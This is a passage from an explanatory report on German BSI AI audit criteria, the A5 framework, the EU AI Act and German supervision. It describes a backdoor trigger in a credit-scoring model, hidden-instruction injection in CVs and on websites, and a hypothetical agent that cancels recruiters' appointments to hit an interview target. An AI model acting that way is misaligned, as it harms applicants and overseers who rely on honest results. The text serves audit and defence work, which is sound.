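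An ordinary test would probably miss this. If one applicant in 50,000 has the trigger, a sample of 10,000 applications has an 82% chance of containing none. The auditor can search more directly by taking 1,000 rejected applications and running each one with every German postcode. Germany has about 8,200 postcodes, so this takes about 8.2 million runs, which is a modest task for a small scoring model. A postcode would stand out if it turned far more rejections into approvals than neighbouring postcodes did.

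The attacker can make this search much harder by using a trigger that combines a postcode with one of 100 occupations and one of 1,000 possible loan amounts. The same search would then take 820 billion runs, so the auditor would have to rely on smarter searches, which may miss the trigger, and on records of where the data came from. For backdoors, a document check can therefore be the better protection, because it may show that only a small group could have inserted the records, though the bank still needs that group to be trustworthy.

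#### Use so far

Alongside the catalogue, the BSI published a study describing how the criteria were developed and validated in the AICRIV-Finanz project. According to d-fine, the work drew on real uses of AI in finance and on laws, standards and risk assessments. The study also shows how to apply individual criteria with suitable methods and tools, from development to monitoring in operation. This makes the catalogue better tested than AIC4, whose criteria came without a comparable public trial. But a trial by the project's own team provides little evidence of whether two independent auditors would reach the same verdict on the same system.

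There is little evidence from outside the project. In August 2025 an auditor at the security firm usd said in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) that audits of this kind were already under way in the financial sector. The text names no bank and gives no results, and usd sells such audits. The consultancies d-fine, iason and ADVISORI also have a commercial interest in the subject, so their praise for the catalogue deserves less weight than their descriptions of its contents, which are useful.

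Banks also have to consider guidance from their supervisor. On 18 December 2025 BaFin, Germany's financial supervisory authority, completed its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), on the IT risks of AI under DORA. It covers AI systems from development and testing to operation and shutdown. According to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*, BaFin wants more testing for more critical business functions. Credit scoring therefore needs more testing than a chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours. A supervisor's guidance matters more to a bank than a voluntary catalogue, so the finance catalogue may be most useful as a source of tests for satisfying BaFin.

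### Generative AI in the federal administration

The BSI wrote its *Kriterienkatalog für generative KI in der Verwaltung* as a non-binding guide for federal authorities and published it only in German. According to usd, it covers AI systems from development through operation to decommissioning and includes guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular review. Organisations outside the federal government can use it too.

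When an authority rents a model from an outside provider, the most important part of this work comes before it signs the contract. At that stage it can ask where the provider stores the authority's inputs, which version of the model it will get and what evidence exists about the training data, and it can choose another provider if the answers are poor. A year later, after building an application around the model and training its staff, it may accept answers it would have rejected before signing.

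The catalogue covers decommissioning, which is easy to overlook. When an authority stops using a chatbot, the provider may still hold old conversations, and a database may still hold embeddings of internal documents. Alt and colleagues warned that an attacker can reconstruct text from embeddings. Switching off the chatbot doesn't delete this data, so the authority needs proof that the provider has deleted it.

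#### From a risk to a criterion

The example below pairs risk R1, dependence on the provider, from the BSI's list of generative AI risks with a criterion worded for this illustration.

| Risk, after Alt and colleagues | A criterion an auditor could judge |
|---|---|
| The provider changes or withdraws the model, and the application no longer works as expected | The authority knows which version is in use, receives notice of changes and repeats its acceptance test before a new version answers the public |

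The auditor can check the first two parts of this criterion in the contract and the system's records. The third part is harder to check, because the authority has to decide what result would stop the new version. According to QA Financial, BaFin's guidance also treats unannounced changes to outside models as a particular risk of generative AI.

Suppose a federal authority tests two versions of its chatbot with the same 500 questions from the public. The old version answers 470 correctly (94%) and the new one 455 (91%). If the authority treats these as two separate samples, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the drop of 3 points could be due to chance. The authority might release the new version on that basis.

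It would overlook useful information, because both versions answered the same questions. If, for example, 25 questions went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the new version is very probably worse. If the versions were equally good, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.7% of the time.

A 3-point decline may still be acceptable if the new version is safer in other ways, or if the errors concern opening hours. The decline would be much worse if all 25 new errors concerned deadlines for appeals. The authority should also repeat the test several times, since a generative model can answer the same question differently on another day.

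### Who sets the pass mark

In all three catalogues, the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI system is mostly responsible for deciding what is good enough.

| Catalogue | What the BSI provides | Who mainly decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| QUAIDAL | Ten criteria, 143 metrics and methods | The provider that prepares the data |
| Finance | Almost 100 criteria, test methods, possible tools | The bank or insurer, with its auditor if it hires one |
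| Administration | Guidance on risks, documentation and review | The authority that uses the system |

Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, argued that the two sector catalogues do not set specific methods, thresholds or test processes, unlike security standards from ISO/IEC or NIST (the American standards institute). She said companies therefore need a lot of internal or outside expertise to apply the catalogues. She also pointed out that the BSI regards meeting the criteria only as a "possible contribution" to complying with the AI Act.

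Her criticism is partly right, and her point about thresholds identifies the main weakness. The finance catalogue does suggest methods for each criterion, although a bank can choose among them. The comparison with other standards is fair for cryptography, where NIST specifies how long a key must be. It is less fair for AI, since neither NIST's AI risk management framework nor ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, sets a general pass mark. A consultancy that sells help with the catalogues also has some interest in emphasising how much expertise they require.

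As with AIC4, no single number would suit every use, but the organisation that chooses a limit usually doesn't bear all the losses from a mistake. If the bank earns €400 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €4,000 on one that defaults, it will accept up to ten wrong rejections to avoid one default. A wrong rejection may cost an applicant far more than €400 if she needs the loan to repair the car that gets her to work, and a limit based on the bank's losses doesn't include that loss.

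The BSI could reduce this problem without choosing the numbers itself. It could require the bank to set its limits in writing before the test, explain whose losses it considered, and publish the limits with the results. The bank could then no longer merge groups or switch fairness measures after seeing an unwelcome result. An auditor could also compare the limits of several banks and ask the most lenient bank to justify its limits.

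It is also unclear who would coordinate the limits for federal authorities. The digital ministry's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (BMDS) set out shared values and rules for users. According to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, the government has left open whether the digital ministry wants binding standards of its own or whether each ministry will decide separately where AI may be used. The questioners fear that levels of protection will differ within one administration and that authorities will adopt AI to save money before settling such matters. One ministry could then accept the chatbot that answers 91% of questions correctly, while another rejects it as too unreliable. A citizen who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer would have trouble finding out which standard had applied.

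## The general audit framework A5 and the EU AI Act

In July 2026, a year after the three specialised catalogues, the BSI released the community draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), a framework for auditing AI systems in general. Companies were by then preparing for the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems include protection against most of the attacks on the BSI's threat lists. Because only the Act is binding, a company that pays for an A5 audit will want to know how far the audit report helps it meet the Act's requirements.

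### The draft of July 2026

According to usd, A5 is meant for everyone along the AI supply chain, including those who provide, develop, operate or oversee a system. AIC4 covers only cloud services. Suppose a software company uses another company's language model to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers who run it on their own servers. AIC4 wouldn't apply to this program, but under A5 the model supplier, the software company and the employers could each commission a report.

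Three reports can all be accurate and still leave a risk unaddressed. The software company may assume that employers check applications for hidden instructions, while the employers assume that the program filters them out. Nobody would notice the problem without reading the reports side by side.

The first published criteria form a base module that applies to any technology and any use. The BSI can add modules for particular technologies or sectors to such a base, although usd names none in its notice. A common base saves work, because every AI system needs somebody responsible for it, a record of its versions and a plan for incidents. But a criterion that fits every system can't be very specific about any of them. An invented example is, "Before releasing a new version, the company tests it against the attacks it has identified as relevant."

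| System | A relevant attack | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign classifier | Small changes to every pixel | Share of signs misread at a stated attack strength |
| Program that ranks applicants | White text in a CV that praises the applicant | Number of places the applicant rises |
| Agent that books business trips | An instruction hidden on a hotel's website | Share of attempts that lead to an unauthorised booking |

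All three companies could meet the criterion, but nobody could compare their results. A further module for one kind of system could specify the measurement, the attack strength and perhaps a limit.

A5 takes its audit method, an attestation under ISAE 3000, from C5. This is practical because firms that audit cloud services already know the procedure. But it also means that A5 starts with the same weakness as AIC4: a clean report doesn't show that a system is hard to manipulate.

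A5 provides criteria and a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. According to usd, it does so "for the first time", which is true only of AI systems in general. AIC4 provided both for cloud services in 2021, and the finance catalogue provided criteria and test methods for banks in 2025.

The BSI accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026. As of early December, it seems to have published neither a final version nor a reply to the comments. usd already lists A5 among the frameworks it audits AI systems against. A company that buys such an audit now should have the contract state which version applies, because the criteria may still change.

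It is also unclear whether A5 will replace AIC4. A5 would be a natural successor, since a framework for any technology can cover cloud services too, and the BSI has decided not to update AIC4. But usd doesn't describe A5 as a successor, and a general base module may not match the detail of AIC4's criteria on model training and attack tests. Until the BSI decides, cloud customers have little reason to stop asking for AIC4 reports.

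### What the Act requires on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The strictest duties in the Act apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products. The program that ranks applicants would be a high-risk system.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. If it keeps learning in operation, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs are fed back as training data. Otherwise, a program that screens job applicants and learns from past hiring decisions could favour the kind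 of person it has already recommended.

The article's list of attacks is close to the BSI's. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to deceive the model and attacks on confidentiality. Within a few years, evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks have gone from being research topics to being covered by binding law.

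The Act sets no numerical threshold for how much protection is enough. Suppose the software company tests its program with 1,000 manipulated CVs, and 50 of them move the applicant into the top ten. Whether a 5% success rate for such attacks is "appropriate" may depend on how many people apply, whether a recruiter reads every application and what better defences would cost. The Act leaves such details to technical standards.

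### How a harmonised standard works

The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. This means an authority must assume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

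A standard might, for example, allow no more than 2% of a fixed set of manipulated CVs to reach the top ten. A company that met this standard would not have to argue about what "appropriate" means. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the Act. The Act provides two other routes to a presumption of conformity. The Commission can issue common specifications if suitable standards are missing, and a European cybersecurity certificate can count towards the cybersecurity requirements. A catalogue from a national authority does not create a presumption, regardless of its quality.

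By December 2026 this system was only partly in place. EN 18286, the standard on quality management for the Act, appeared in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. A European standard gives rise to the presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal.

Other parts are at an earlier stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft on logging dated July 2026. According to DIN, the draft on human oversight was published on 7 August and was open for comment until 7 October. Another project, DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, is to describe how providers and testing bodies check a system against all the requirements of the Act.

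This order fits the Certification Readiness Matrix of 2022, which rated records as easier to audit than resistance to attacks. A standard can require a log entry for every ranking without resolving any scientific dispute. To set a limit for manipulated CVs, standard-setters would have to agree on the attacks, their strength and the number of attempts, which none of the BSI's catalogues has settled either.

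Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* acknowledges that the standard for these assessments is still missing, but argues that auditors can already work effectively with a structured, risk-based approach. Its example is a person whose loan application an AI system rejects without giving a reason. The argument is convincing for finding faults, because an auditor doesn't need a European standard to discover that a bank can't explain its rejections. It is weaker for concluding that a system is acceptable, because two competent auditors may disagree about what is acceptable.

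### The postponed deadline

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. New transparency duties for certain AI systems and AI-generated content took effect that day, and the Commission and national authorities gained powers to check compliance and punish breaches, according to *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Bitkom complained that too many questions were still open.

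The EU had meanwhile moved other deadlines through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, according to the title of Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026). High-risk systems now have until December 2027, according to *Personal Liability and a New Regulator* (2026). The same article mentions fines of up to €35 million, but that maximum applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The Act as adopted in 2024 caps fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies).

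The delay gives the standards organisations more time, and companies could use it to practise. If the software company commissions an A5 audit in early 2027 and learns that nobody has tested the program with manipulated CVs, it has months to correct this before the duty applies. But the company risks preparing for the wrong requirements, since the European standards may require different measurements.

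### Who supervises the Act in Germany

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill for the German law, published by the Bundestag. Germany was almost a year late. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the adoption of the law on 12 June 2026. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, then let it pass. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* called for capable supervisory structures to be set up quickly.

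The law, known as KI-MIG, makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central authority but leaves some sectors to others. BaFin oversees AI in the financial sector, and the state media authorities oversee it in the media. The Bundesnetzagentur covers areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers, so it would be responsible for the applicant program. A coordination centre at the agency helps the other authorities with complex decisions. Parliament also gave the centre the task of providing recommendations for inspections, so that the Act is applied consistently across Germany.

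The BSI has four tasks that matter for auditing, though it doesn't lead this supervision. They appear in its March statement to parliament on the bill, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026).

| Task under the KI-MIG | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Report suspected security flaws in high-risk systems | The BSI learns of a way to manipulate the applicant program and informs the Bundesnetzagentur |
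| Write binding requirements for technical security tests, jointly with the Bundesnetzagentur | Inspectors use the same attacks on every applicant program |
| Authorise the bodies that assess biometric high-risk systems | A testing company must convince the BSI of its competence before it can assess face recognition |
| Contribute to European guidelines and standards | Criteria from the BSI's catalogues may find their way into a harmonised standard |

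The joint test requirements may become more important than A5. Unlike the BSI's voluntary catalogues, a binding procedure would have to specify at least what an inspector does, and it would be odd to specify the attack without saying which result is acceptable. Germany can't add its own product requirements to an EU regulation, so the procedure would probably bind the inspecting authorities and not the companies directly, though companies would still be wise to run the same tests before the inspectors do.

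Parliament left the bill's section on the BSI unchanged, but the amendments in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) require the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, by the end of January 2028. If the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, that evaluation will cover at most about two months of experience with them. A fuller evaluation is due within three years. It must cover, among other things, the authorities' resources, how well they cooperate and how practical companies find the system.

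### What an A5 report could do for a company

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. The software company would check its quality management, compare its technical documentation with the requirements and verify that it developed the program as documented. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

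An A5 report would therefore add an independent check before the sale, which the Act doesn't require. The check could reveal that the documentation describes an old version, or that the attack tests were documented but never run. Employers could use the report to compare suppliers. If the Bundesnetzagentur later investigated the program, the report would be evidence that the company had taken care, and the records behind it would already be in order.

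The audit report couldn't replace the company's own assessment or its declaration. It would create no presumption of conformity, so the company would still have to explain why its level of protection is appropriate. Authorities in other countries wouldn't have to give the report any weight either. A Spanish inspector, for example, must respect the presumption created by a harmonised standard but may not know A5. The Bundesnetzagentur could also reach a different conclusion from the auditor, because it applies the Act and the auditor applies the BSI's criteria.

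Some biometric systems face stricter rules. A company that sells software for identifying visitors to a stadium from camera images may assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Where these don't exist, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out such assessments. In Germany the BSI grants this authorisation for biometrics. An accountant who signs A5 reports isn't a notified body, so the company would have to pay for a second assessment, though it could submit much of the same evidence.

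A5's longer-term value may lie in what it contributes to European standards, which the BSI helps to write. A criterion that German auditors had applied to 50 systems would be a better starting point than one that a committee had only discussed. For that to happen, companies have to commission audits and somebody has to collect the results. If the BSI receives no reports, as with AIC4, it will learn little from the framework.

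### Systems that change faster than their audits

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that audits based on documents and a fixed date cannot keep pace with AI agents. Agents can write their own code and change quickly, and the same task may turn out differently each time. An agent may also run for only ten minutes and be deleted before the audit.

The trouble with varying behaviour is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose the software company adds an agent that writes to applicants and arranges interviews. It handles 3,000 tasks a day, and once in every 2,000 tasks it sends somebody another applicant's documents. An auditor watches 500 tasks. The probability of seeing no such error is

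(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 78%.

The auditor will probably miss the error, even though the agent makes it about three times every two days. The auditor would be even less likely to find it by reading the company's policies instead.

An agent can also complete a task in an unacceptable way. *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), an article in the German Informatics Society's *Das Informatik-Magazin*, compares AI systems to a school class that plans to break into the staff room. The class would presumably do well in the exam. Similarly, an agent told to arrange ten interviews by Friday might cancel the recruiters' other appointments to make room. A test that counts interviews would show a perfect result, so the auditor also needs records of the steps the agent took.

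#### Repeated audits

The simplest answer is to audit more often than once a year, the interval that the BSI suggests for AIC4 reports. If a fault appears at a random time in a one-year audit period, and the report comes out three months after the period ends, customers wait nine months on average to read about it. With quarterly audits and reports one month after each quarter, the average wait falls to two and a half months. An agent can still do considerable damage in that time, and the company has to pay for four audits a year.

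Type 2 reports also help because they cover a whole period, but the auditor needs records from all of it. The Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. A company that deletes them after six months could leave a yearly audit with only half the logs. A5 could close this gap with a criterion that ties the storage period to the audit period.

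Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The software company could describe in advance how it will retrain the ranking model every two weeks and which test results would stop a release. Adding the agent would be a substantial modification if the original assessment covered only a program that ranks applicants, because writing to them and arranging interviews changes the intended purpose.

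#### Continuous monitoring

Lupo and colleagues instead propose continuous assurance, which collects evidence about the system while it runs. The ETSI specification that Fraunhofer FOKUS helped to write takes a similar approach. Companies can use it to assess themselves or have an outside party do so. The choice matters because a company that monitors itself can also decide which alarms to ignore.

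For the interview agent, monitoring solves the problem of the small sample. In a 30-day month, the agent handles 90,000 tasks and makes about 45 of the serious errors. Suppose a monitoring program detects 60% of these errors and raises false alarms on 1% of the other tasks. It finds 27 errors, misses 18 and produces about 900 false alarms, so about one alarm in 34 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the work takes 31 hours a month, which a company of any size can manage. The company would notice the fault within days.

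Somebody has to verify the 60% figure. An auditor could plant 100 known errors among the agent's tasks and count how many trigger alarms. If the monitor catches 60, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The auditor could also check who receives the alarms and what they did about last month's. This would be a good use of a yearly type 2 audit, because the monitoring program checks the agent every day and changes much less often than the agent does.

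Monitoring detects harm only after an agent has acted, or at best while it is acting. If an agent sends an applicant's documents to a stranger, an alarm ten seconds later does little to help the applicant. For irreversible errors, it is better to restrict what the agent may do, for example by giving it access to only one applicant's files at a time. An auditor can check that restriction on a fixed date, and the result remains valid until someone changes the access rights.

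### The TÜV associations and the most capable models

The software company in the example depends on a language model it did not build. If that model follows hidden instructions, every product based on it inherits the problem. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks. The Commission supervises these duties, not the Bundesnetzagentur or the BSI. The Act doesn't require an outside organisation to run the tests.

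*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a whitepaper by the German inspection companies' association TÜV-Verband and the testing venture TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier AI models, the development of testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. The headline of *Frontier-KI*, a report in the trade magazine manage it on 3 November 2026, summarised the demand as independent tests instead of trust in manufacturers.

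On 27 November, little more than three weeks later, the same magazine, *manage it*, ran the headline *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* ("TÜV organisations move AI certification into regular operation"). The inspection companies sell tests, so their call of 2026 serves their commercial interest, unlike their admission in 2021 that the methods weren't ready. The call should therefore carry only as much weight as the reasons given for it.

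Those reasons are fairly strong. A manufacturer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the results it publishes. It also loses money if the tests delay a release. An outside tester could run the same attacks on several manufacturers' models, and thousands of companies that build on these models could use the results of tests that none of them could afford to repeat.

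But a separate testing company is not fully independent if the manufacturer selects and pays it, because a strict tester may lose the next contract. TÜV companies have faced this problem with other products. A public body such as Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute would not depend on the manufacturer's fees, but it has no power to demand access to a model. Testers also need people who can find new attacks on the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the manufacturers.
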